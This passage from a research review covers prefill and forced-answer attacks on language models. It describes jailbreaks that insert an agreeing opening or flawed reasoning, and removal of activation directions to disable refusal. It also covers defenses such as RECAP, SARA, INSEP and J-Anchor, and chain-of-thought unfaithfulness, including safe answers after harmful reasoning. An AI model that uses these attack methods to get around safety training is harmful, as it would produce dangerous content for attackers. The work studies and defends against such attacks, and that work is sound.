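Here q₁ and q₂ are the two questions and a₁ is the forced answer to the first. Suppose a model gives Yes a 70% probability on the second question after a forced Yes, and 40% after a forced No. The log-odds of Yes are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, after the forced Yes and ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405, after the forced No. The coupling is the first minus the second, about 1.25. A positive coupling means that forcing Yes rather than No on the first question makes Yes more likely on the second, and a negative coupling means that it makes Yes less likely.

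Log-odds magnify changes near certainty. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than the coupling in the example, although the model would almost always say Yes in both cases. This affects the measurements here because, in about two-thirds of the test pairs, the chat models already gave their answer to the second question at least 99% probability when it was asked alone. The forced answer shifted the probability of the next one by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, where the average shift was 71 points.

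To find what produced the effect, Armstrong subtracted the activations at a forced No from those at a forced Yes, separately for each question. The resulting directions were similar enough across topics to average into one shared direction for each model. Removing that direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, whereas removing a random direction from the chat models left between 75% and 106%. The more similar the individual directions for two questions were, the more positive the coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85.

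Most of the influence of a forced answer therefore travels along one direction. Subtracting No from Yes picks out whatever distinguishes the two words, so this direction may not exist to keep answers consistent. Armstrong checked this by asking each question alone, with the direction removed from every token except the first, where removal most damaged general performance. Sixteen of the 19 chat models kept at least 90% of their answers. Qwen3-4B kept only 66% and Qwen3-1.7B only 60%, so in those models the direction also carries part of a general leaning towards Yes or No.

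### When a forced answer pushes the other way

Only 19% of couplings were positive in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas a simple tendency to stay consistent would make most of them positive. Some negative couplings make sense, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But every model received the same pairs, and the positive share ranged from 12% to 100% across models, so the content of the questions cannot explain most of the variation.

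Training accounts for some of the questions that moved the opposite way. Armstrong added a fixed amount of the shared direction and recorded which way each second question moved. In the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, no question moved the opposite way, but in their chat versions 49% and 14% did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 21% in the base version to 43% in the chat version. All three pairs changed the same way, but three is a small sample. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later chat model built on the same base as Qwen3-4B, the share was 96%.

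The instructions at the start of the conversation can matter as much as training. In most of the experiments, Armstrong told the model to answer as an adult in an opinion survey, and under that instruction 12% of couplings in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 were positive. When Armstrong kept the questions and forced answers the same but told the model that it was a helpful assistant, 81% were positive.

The use of forced answers may contribute to the reversals. Many of these questions have an obvious answer, so one of the two forced words is often one the model would almost never have said. Such an off-policy answer could prompt a correction that the model's own answer would not. Armstrong lists the use of inserted answers and the restriction to yes-or-no questions among the study's limits.

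### A correct first token

A forced token can also correct a model's answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave factual questions to 16 chat models and started each reply with the first token of the correct answer. They focused on answers of at least two tokens, so that the model had to supply the rest. This token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It also made some correct answers wrong, from about 4% of them in the largest models to 37% in the smallest.

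The benefit depended on which token the researchers forced. On Llama-3.1 8B, a generic opening that only announced an answer changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three question sets, while the correct first token raised it by 13 to 21 points. Forcing the model's most probable wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models they tested this way. A random token lowered it by an average of 23 points across all 16 models.

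The first token gives away part of the answer. Anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions of the same type and gave each question both its own correct start and its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model had considered the two starts about equally likely beforehand. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This preference is modest, but a hint that revealed only the type of answer would not produce it.

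Other evidence also suggests that the model could produce some of these answers without the forced token. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times without a hint, at least one attempt succeeded on 77% of the errors that the forced token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Finding the right start unaided is harder. Having the model try 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it was most confident in helped little, because it was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

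*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) shows one way a model can miss an answer it partly favors. The study measured next-token probabilities without forcing any tokens. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and about half the probability was on tokens that could begin one of its accepted names. Because that half was split among "Saint", "St" and "C", the most likely single token was the start of "Moscow", at 31%. Forcing "Saint" would prevent the model from starting its answer with "Moscow".

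Across nine chat models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers came with at least 20% probability on tokens that could begin the right one. These figures probably overstate how often the model had the right answer, because in about four-fifths of these cases it chose such a token and then continued incorrectly. When a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", for example, some of the probability on "Adam" may have been for Levine. In the remaining cases, where the first token was wrong, larger chat models gave that token more probability, up to 57% in the Qwen models. Base models of the same sizes stayed near 30%, so instruction tuning seems to raise the probability of the chosen first token whether or not it is right.

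### One mechanism or two

With both forced openings and first-token cues, inserted text matters when it settles a choice the model still had to make. "Sure, here is" settles whether the model will refuse, even though it contains nothing about the harmful answer. A generic opening to a factual question leaves the choice between Paris and London as open as before, while the first letter of the answer settles it. Kwon's base-model result supports this view because it shows that an opening can influence a model even without safety training.

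Armstrong's negative couplings are harder to explain by a general drive towards consistency. A forced answer in an earlier turn does not determine the answer to the next question, which the model gives in a new turn, and its influence can be positive or negative. Kwon and Armstrong both tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. It complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests under Kwon's prefill, but only 18% of its couplings in Armstrong's survey were positive. So the same model almost always followed a forced opening but usually moved against a forced earlier answer. A single drive towards consistency should have pushed it the same way in both tests.

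The studies probably share a mechanism but differ in how the model uses the inserted text. In each case, later tokens draw on the inserted ones, including in the base models in Kwon's and Armstrong's experiments. In an unfinished reply, the model most likely continues the earlier words. After a finished answer, it can treat those words as evidence about the next question, a position to keep, or something to balance, depending partly on training and instructions. This is an inference from separate experiments on different tasks. Removing Armstrong's shared direction during a prefill attack would test it directly. If refusals came back, the two effects would have more in common than their opposite signs suggest.

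## Training models to recover from a bad start

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at recovering from a bad opening. Recovery training provides that practice by inserting bad openings and either showing the model how to recover or rewarding it for doing so. Other defenses make refusal harder to disable, or restore it while the model is writing.

### Recovery examples

In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed recovery examples as a remedy for shallow safety alignment. Each example consists of a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. From these examples, the model learns to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer.

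In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested this training on five chat models as a comparison for their own method. The average success rate of six attacks that change the user's request fell from 28% to 11%. But the models also refused many more harmless questions that sound dangerous. The share they answered fell from 92% to 59% on average, and from 98% to 26% for Llama 3 8B. Gemma 2 9B still answered all 50 of these questions, but the attacks still succeeded against it 40% of the time, compared with 48% before the training.

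### RECAP

Recovery examples give the model a fixed text to imitate. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead let the model work out its own recovery and reward it when it succeeds. Their method for reasoning models, RECAP, dates from October 2025 and places the bad opening in the chain of thought.

They began by measuring how easily inserted reasoning misleads such models. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small model with weak safety training and inserted them into the reasoning of larger ones. A 32-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 72% of harmful requests on its own, but to only 35% when its reasoning began with the small model's words. Better reasoning also improved safety, as a 7-billion-parameter model went from 36% safe answers to 64% when given 200 words of reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter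 model.

The RECAP training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For the harmful requests, the flawed reasoning came from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that often reasons towards complying. For the harmless ones, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of that model on safety examples until it tended to refuse, and used its reasons for refusing. They inserted 500 words of this text into half of the harmful and harmless prompts, and none into the other half or the mathematics problems.

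From each starting point, the model writes a group of attempts, each containing the rest of the reasoning and a final answer. The reward R depends only on the request and the final answer. The training then compares each attempt i with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. This applies only to tokens after the inserted text, so the training changes how the model continues from flawed reasoning, not how likely it is to write that reasoning.

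Suppose a safe answer earns a reward of 1, an unsafe answer earns 0, and two of eight attempts end safely. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage A is 1.73 for the safe attempts and −0.58 for the others. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and give the model nothing to learn from, so the method discards the prompt. The model can therefore learn only from prefilled bad starts that it already recovers from in some attempts.

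The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The middle column shows results after the same reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but without the inserted text.

| Test | Before training | Training without prefills | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, plain harmful requests | 58% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers, flawed reasoning inserted | 45% | 79% | 99% |
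| Safe answers, WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 24% | 73% | 89% |
| Helpfulness score, harmless requests that sound harmful | 90 | 78 | 92 |
| Score on MATH-500 | 81% | 82% | 84% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning was enough for undisguised harmful requests. RECAP did better when the researchers inserted flawed reasoning, and also on disguised requests with nothing inserted. It also avoided the loss of helpfulness that came with ordinary training, probably because half of the examples that taught it to recover began with an unjustified refusal. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had similar safety gains, but ordinary training had not made that model less helpful.

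Variations on the recipe support the idea that learning to correct a bad start is what makes the model safer. When the researchers inserted safe reasoning instead of flawed reasoning, the model ended up less safe than with no prefills. It could earn the reward by following the inserted text, so it learned little about how to recover. Prefilling every harmful request also worked less well than prefilling half, because the model then never practised starting safely by itself.

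### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP gives a safe answer the same reward whether the reasoning before it was safe or harmful. A follow-up paper, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, September 2026), checks whether the reasoning and the answer agree about safety. It counts reasoning as safe if the model recognized the harm and turned away from it in at least one sentence, or if a judge found the whole text harmless.

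Inserted reasoning increased disagreement in nine of ten combinations of model and test set. In Gemma 4 8B, the share of responses that disagreed rose from 6% to 37% on one set, while the share of safe answers fell only from 99% to 97%. Zhou and colleagues call such disagreement "deceptive safety alignment", although it does not show that the model intends to mislead anyone. The disagreement matters for security because an attacker may be able to read the harmful reasoning.

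Their method, SARA, splits the reward for a harmful request between the reasoning and the answer:

R = ½ · R(reasoning) · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R(answer)

The two scores on the right run from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). N is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number before the first sentence in which the model recognizes the harm and turns away from it. If there is no such sentence, k equals N and the first term of the reward is zero. Suppose the reasoning has 20 sentences and a safety score of 0.9, the model turns away in the fifth sentence, and the answer scores 1. The reward is then ½ × 0.9 × 0.8 + ½, or 0.86. If the model never turned away in its reasoning, the same answer would earn only 0.5. For harmless requests, the reward depends only on the answer's helpfulness. Half of the training prompts contain flawed reasoning, as in RECAP.

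Zhou and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it with inserted reasoning:

| What the training rewarded | Reasoning turned away | Safe answers | Reasoning and answer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 53.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| Safe answer (RECAP) | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% |
| Safe reasoning overall | 64.2% | 99.4% | 15.6% |
| Turning away early | 71.6% | 93.3% | 18.5% |
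| All three (SARA) | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% |

The second row agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that RECAP makes almost all final answers safe under this attack. It also shows that a safe answer does not always mean the model recovered. The reasoning and the answer disagreed in 29% of responses, and nearly all of these must have been safe answers after unsafe reasoning. In terms of the pencil sum, these responses are closer to bypass than to recovery.

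Zhou and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the answer teaches the model to separate harmful from harmless requests mainly when it starts the answer. In three models, activations for harmful and harmless requests differed more at that point than at the start of the reasoning. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward, so the experiment in the table is better evidence. In that experiment, rewarding only the reasoning produced as many safe answers as rewarding only the answer, with about half the disagreement.

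SARA's advantage was smaller in a 14-billion-parameter model, where disagreement was 15% with SARA and 19% with RECAP, and the share of safe answers was lower with SARA, at 96% compared with 99%. On one hard set of harmless requests, SARA raised the smaller model's helpfulness score from 68 to 91, while RECAP left it at 67. The larger model started at 98 and changed little with either method. SARA kept scores in mathematics and general knowledge within a point of the originals.

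### Making refusal harder to remove

Removing a single direction from a model's activations can stop it from refusing, so Coalson and Hong's own method trains the model to have several independent ways to refuse. The method uses no bad openings. A system is *fail-closed* if it denies access when part of it breaks.

Each round of training starts by finding a direction that the model needs for refusal. That direction is then removed at every layer and token while the model is fine-tuned on its own earlier refusals, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. The next round removes the new direction along with all the earlier ones. To protect ordinary use, the model is also trained to keep its original predictions on harmless requests. After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%.

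For the prefill test, Coalson and Hong inserted the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing answer. The average attack success rate over five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three models stayed at or below 5.5%, while Llama 3 8B remained between 83.5% and 87.5%. Yet Llama 3 8B had the lowest attack success rate of the five, 0.5%, when attacks changed the user's request. Having several ways to refuse therefore did not teach it to refuse once it had begun an agreeing answer. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills.

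Their method made models less willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, but by less than the recovery examples did. The average fell from 92% to 80%, and accuracy on general tests dropped by about half a point.

*INSEP*, from November 2026, combines a change to refusal with training on prefills. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, designed it mainly against edits to a model's parameters that delete refusal, like those behind the modified copies that Struppek and colleagues used for comparison. An attacker finds the direction to delete by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. INSEP fine-tunes the model so that the two groups overlap along this direction. The training reduces

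d = (difference between the group means)² / (sum of the group variances)

where the means and variances are those of the activations measured along the direction. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the direction went from separating the two groups almost perfectly to separating them no better than chance. Another direction still separated them almost perfectly, so the model had not lost the information it needed to recognize harm.

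A separate part of the training covers prefills. The researchers insert one of 86 agreeing openings, chosen at random, before the refusal to each harmful request, and the model learns to continue with its own usual refusal. They then test it with different openings. The average harm score over eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.339 to 0.036. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 0.101 to 0.022 with the full method and to 0.062 without the prefill part, so about half of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

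The trained Qwen model refused about 6% of harmless requests, up from 5% before, and kept its score on a general knowledge test. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused about 22% after training, whereas none of the eight original models refused more than about 10%.

### Restoring refusal during the reply

Defenders can also correct a model's activations as it writes, without changing its parameters. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) first tracked signals for harm and refusal through a prefill. Both weakened as the prefill grew longer. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with a harmless request, but the harm signal remained higher. This agrees with evidence from Kwon and from Chua and colleagues that models can detect harm while complying.

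J-Anchor, also from November 2026, takes two readings at the token that marks the assistant's turn, just before the prefill, so the prefill can't alter them. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that relates activations to words in the model's vocabulary, to measure how strongly the activations at that token point towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and towards words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". The larger reading, multiplied by 2 or 3 depending on the model, becomes the target for the refusal signal. Whenever that signal drops too low in the prefill or the reply, J-Anchor adds what is missing. It makes no change for requests with low readings.

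The researchers tested short fixed openings and prefills of 500 tokens on three sets of harmful requests. In three models, the long prefills succeeded 83% to 94% of the time without a defense and at most 2.5% of the time with J-Anchor. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, gave harmful answers to 91% of one set after long prefills without a defense and 11.5% with J-Anchor.

On one set of requests with long prefills, Qwen3.5-4B gave harmful answers 5% of the time when J-Anchor corrected only the reply, and 18% when it corrected only the prefill. By contrast, Kwon's harm signal had almost no effect when added to generated tokens alone, perhaps because it covered only the start of the reply. J-Anchor raises the refusal signal instead and keeps correcting it until the reply ends.

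With random directions added by the same rule, attacks using long prefills still succeeded 53% to 81% of the time in three models, so the content of the correction mattered there. In Gemma 4, random directions cut the rate to 0.3%, so J-Anchor's result on that model is weaker evidence that the refusal signal itself stopped the attacks.

Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0 to 5 percentage points in the three main models. Mathematics scores stayed close to the originals, but only because J-Anchor skips requests that look harmless. Without that check, Qwen3.5-4B's score on MATH-500 fell from 87% to 43%. Yang and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests without prefills, so their figures do not cover cases where a developer prefills an ordinary reply. Anyone running an open-weight model can also run it without J-Anchor.

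### Openings outside the training set

Every opening that RECAP inserts is wrong, so a model could do well on the prefilled prompts by always reversing the inserted text, without judging the request. The better results on disguised requests are evidence against this explanation, since those tests had no inserted text to reverse. A more direct test would insert sound reasoning and check whether the trained model still follows it.

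Peng and colleagues varied the flawed reasoning in several ways. In their main test, it came from a different model than in training. In another experiment, a Qwen model trained on flawed reasoning from a Llama model did as well as one trained on reasoning from another Qwen model. They also replaced the entire chain of thought, so that the model had to answer without any reasoning of its own. After training with prefills, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model still gave safe answers 98% of the time, compared with 70% after training without them. When they inserted the same flawed reasoning three times, with an instruction to start again each time, the figures were 97% and 70%.

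Recovery carried over less well to other kinds of attack. Models trained with prefills gave safe answers to 79% to 85% of requests disguised as code, compared with 52% to 63% for models trained without them. Zhou and colleagues tested H-CoT, an attack on the model's reasoning that was not seen in training. RECAP and SARA both raised the share of safe answers from 16% to between 50% and 56%, so the attack still worked almost half the time.

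RECAP's tests also let the model begin its own answer. Brůna and colleagues found that planted reasoning was far more effective when they forced the answer's opening too, so RECAP's results may not predict how a model would continue from half a sentence of agreement. INSEP's test forces the answer's opening, but it uses openings similar to the short, agreeing ones used in training, so it is less informative about how a model would continue from a half-written set of instructions.

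Training on bad openings does not guarantee that a model will recover from new ones. Brugere and colleagues also tested ART, another defense against deleted refusals, which trains on harmful openings. On Qwen2.5-7B, its harm score under prefill attack was 0.30, three times the undefended model's. Adding INSEP's prefill training to a third defense, ReFAT, cut its score from 0.53 to 0.20, still twice the undefended level. Other parts of a training method can apparently raise the harm score by more than prefill training lowers it.

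A low harm score can also mislead, because a model that refuses nearly everything will pass any recovery test that contains only harmful requests. A defense called LAT, which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse despite the disturbance, averaged a harm score of 0.003 under prefill attack, far below INSEP's. But the smallest Llama model trained with LAT also refused about 87% of harmless requests.

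## Errors inserted into a model's reasoning

Researchers also test recovery by inserting ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong sum, into a model's reasoning. These tests use questions with known answers, so they are easier to score than tests of whether a reply is harmful. But a right answer alone doesn't show whether the model corrected the mistake or reached the answer without using the flawed step. The difference matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to learn how it reached its answer.

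### Early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised several tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In *early answering*, they cut the reasoning off partway and asked for the final answer. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps probably contributed little to it. In *adding mistakes*, they had a language model put an error into one step and checked whether the answer changed. If it does not change, the tested model may have written its reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

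They illustrate both tests with 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5, which is 120. The model answers 50 when the reasoning stops after its first line and 100 when the reasoning gives the product as 100, so in this example the answer depends on the reasoning text in both tests.

The two tests gave largely similar results. Models relied on the reasoning heavily in some tasks and hardly at all in others. They relied on it most in AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that models depend more on written steps when they cannot do the task without them. Their finding that larger models relied on the reasoning less in most tasks supports this.

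*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a cruder test that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and scores 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. This measures whether the model needs its reasoning at all. It does not measure whether one wrong line affects the answer, because a model could need its reasoning to reach 107 and still ignore a single error in it.

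Lanham and colleagues asked for the final answer in a new turn. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, point out that a new turn lets the model work out the answer again from the question. They therefore made the model continue reasoning in the same turn, directly after the error.

### Easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu started with questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step of its reasoning, either a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, then deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In mathematics problems they changed a number or an operation. In the other questions they inserted a false statement, for example one that ruled out the correct option. A second language model helped sort the 21,238 continuations into three groups.

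| Questions | Accuracy with no error inserted | Bypass | Correction | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The inserted error changed answers to hard questions much more often than answers to easy ones. MMLU provides the clearest evidence because its subjects share a format and received the same kinds of false statement. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model was usually right, to 54% in global facts. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed the errors more often, giving wrong answers 12%, 63% and 66% of the time.

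These results support Lanham and colleagues' suggestion that models depend on their written steps when a task is near the limit of their ability. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites similar evidence from Boppana and colleagues, who probed models' internal states and found that the models settle on answers to easy problems well before the visible reasoning ends.

In the table above, only the mathematics problems contained numerical errors, so the type of error might explain part of the pattern. To check this, Jia and Mu inserted false statements into GSM8K problems, and numerical errors into a harder set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The figures are the shares of wrong answers:

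| Inserted error | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Across all their data, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of error. Error type matters more in the four figures in the table. On the harder arithmetic, the rate of wrong answers was 46 percentage points higher after a numerical error than after a false statement. After a false statement, the rate was only 12 points higher on the harder problems than on the easier ones. A wrong number seems to do the most damage when later steps have to calculate with it. In two other sets of puzzles, on logic and counting, numerical errors did slightly less damage than false statements.

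The size of a numerical error hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number, doubling it, or doubling it and adding 3 produced rates within about 4 points of each other on each task.

The rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three sets, two human readers found wrong answers in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. The order is the same as before, but the differences are smaller.

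### Correction or bypass

The split between correction and bypass is much less certain than the share of wrong answers. Jia and Mu had the judge re-sort the continuations that reached right answers, using four versions of its instructions. Bypass made up from 4% to 89% of them, depending on the version.

In one example, the inserted line states that "not true" evaluates to true. The model then calculates with the right value, false, and never mentions the mistake. This counted as a correction under the main instructions because the model had used the right value, but as a bypass under stricter instructions because nothing in the text showed that the model had noticed the error.

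Two people labeled 500 continuations under the stricter definition and agreed on 97% of them. They classified 86 of the 119 cases in the main "correction" group as bypass. The sample included many disputed cases by design, so it does not give a reliable overall rate, but it suggests that the first table overstates correction.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that models also often detect an error without writing anything about it. The researchers began the reasoning of four reasoning models with a few sensible steps that ended in an arithmetic error, then let the models continue. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. After the inserted line "3 + 4 = 6", a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached $20 in its reasoning. In its final answer, it added 3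 and 4 correctly and gave $18, without mentioning the earlier result.

With an error inserted into their reasoning, three DeepSeek models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning on 55% to 77% of GSM8K problems and corrected the error within the reasoning on fewer than 6%. A small Qwen model corrected the error in its reasoning on 43% of the problems and gave a right answer after wrong reasoning on another 20%.

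Phan and colleagues call these cases hidden self-correction. The text shows only that the reasoning continued from the error and the final answer did not reflect it. The researchers changed the experiment in several ways to find out whether the models had detected the error.

### Designs that separate them

To test whether the models had memorized answers to well-known problems, Phan and colleagues rewrote the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings. The DeepSeek models still gave right answers after wrong reasoning on 69% to 72% of the rewritten problems, so memorization cannot be the main explanation.

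Another possibility is that the models solve the problem again when they write the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues removed the question and left only the faulty reasoning. The rate fell from 74% to 67% for the largest DeepSeek model and from 55% to 41% for the smallest. They conclude that the models do not simply ignore the reasoning.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. In their example, the faulty reasoning repeats every number in the problem, including the 3 and the 4, so a model can add those numbers again without noticing that an earlier line added them wrongly. Removing the question shows that the model can take the facts of the problem from the reasoning, but not that it detects the wrong result.

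Two other variations suggest that models recover at least partly by solving the problem again. When the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the error, the largest DeepSeek model still answered 80% of the GSM8K problems correctly, so it did not need more reasoning to recover. When they tied the final answer to the faulty reasoning by forcing it to begin "Based on my thinking above", the model's rate of correct answers after wrong reasoning fell from 74% to 63% on GSM8K and from 54% to 32% on MATH-500.

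Phan and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal states to distinguish correct answers that followed wrong reasoning from those that followed correct reasoning, and it did so almost perfectly. To check whether the probe was detecting recovery or only the faulty text, they applied it to runs in which the models had failed to recover. It classified 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with about 99% of the real recoveries, so it responded partly to the faulty text and partly to something else.

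Another probe, trained only on runs with faulty reasoning, distinguished recoveries from failures well. Its input was activations averaged over the whole final answer, which contains correct working when the model recovers and incorrect working when it fails. The probe may therefore have detected the correct working rather than the process that led the model to it.

The best evidence for a real checking process comes from changing the activations. Phan and colleagues took the average activations for recoveries, subtracted the average after correct reasoning, and added the difference to new runs. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, this raised the small Qwen model's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting the difference lowered it to just over 50%. Adding the difference also raised all four models' accuracy by about two percentage points on a separate test of finding the first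 mistake in a written solution. That improvement is small, but the test requires the model to locate an error, not just reach the right answer.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) also reports a signal of error, but changing that signal did not correct the errors, which were mistakes the models had made themselves. Given one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning, a probe scored the correct one higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used only the text. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for incorrect chains and 4.87 for correct ones.

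Jia and Mu had a similar result. Their probes predicted fairly well whether a model would bypass an inserted error, correct it or follow it. Adding the direction linked to wrong answers never turned a bypass into a wrong answer in 726 attempts. Even their strongest intervention, which used eight directions, changed only about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error. Phan and colleagues built their pattern from successful recoveries, which may explain its larger effect, but the studies also differ in models and tasks.

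Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the reasoning without inserting an error. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run that had no reasoning. They measured how far this lowered the log-probability of a fixed answer. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of other tokens. Their measure of the reasoning's influence is

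influence = (d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ is the drop from replacing activations at the reasoning tokens and d₂ is the drop in the control. A negative result becomes zero. If the drops are 3 and 1, the influence is 0.5. If they are equal, it is zero, and the reasoning mattered no more than other text.

This method could help distinguish correcting an inserted error from bypassing it, because a model has to use a line to correct it. The evidence so far is very limited. In a pilot with eight questions and a model of 0.5 billion parameters, the influence was zero for both factual questions and between 0 and 0.56 for the three logic questions. Even before the intervention, the model gave every reference answer a probability below 1 in 200,000, so the scores may have little bearing on the answers it would actually give.

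### Recognizing a bad thought and leaving it

A model's ability to correct an error may depend on its ability to recognize one. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities separately. They used four kinds of text: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution to the right question. Five DeepSeek models with 7 to 70 billion parameters first judged whether each text would help with a given question. The researchers then inserted the same texts at the start of the models' reasoning and let the models continue.

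The larger models recognized unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, but they often failed to stop following it when it was inserted into their own turn. The largest drop in accuracy, across all models and kinds of text, was 92% of the original level. The models had trouble both recognizing wrong solutions and recovering from them. They were much better at solving the questions from scratch than at recognizing that someone else's solution was wrong.

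Smaller models sometimes recovered better than larger ones. When the inserted text was the first tenth of some unrelated reasoning, the smallest DeepSeek model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The smallest model in each family was also the least likely to be distracted by a harmful question inserted into its reasoning about a harmless one. When the harmful question was in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek models resisted better than the smaller ones.

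Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the largest model after these short insertions. In 16 of the successes, the model detected that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it returned to the right question only in its final answer, much as in Phan and colleagues' examples. The other 5 were lucky guesses. Counting right answers alone would not have separated these three kinds of success.

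In 28 of the 30 failures, the model kept working on the unrelated subject. In 29 of the 30, it stopped to check itself at least once, but it checked only details of the wrong problem. A sentence that expresses doubt is therefore poor evidence that a model has noticed the inserted text. Telling the models to look for mistakes changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 percentage points.

### Changes to a model's own reasoning

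von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came to a much more favorable conclusion. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved, and on smaller sets of science and logic questions. They took each model's own correct reasoning, interrupted it at one of five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed it in one of seven ways:

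- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters within a step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of reasoning about an unrelated subject

The researchers then generated eight continuations from each changed text. A model passed if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. Most models passed almost every time, whatever the change, although the smallest did noticeably worse. The two strongest models passed more than 99% of the time, even when the researchers inserted five wrong steps with some of the model's own reasoning between them.

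Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. A strong 32-billion-parameter model solved 97% of the problems when it continued altered reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model solved 67% when it continued the strong model's reasoning, about the same as when it continued its own.

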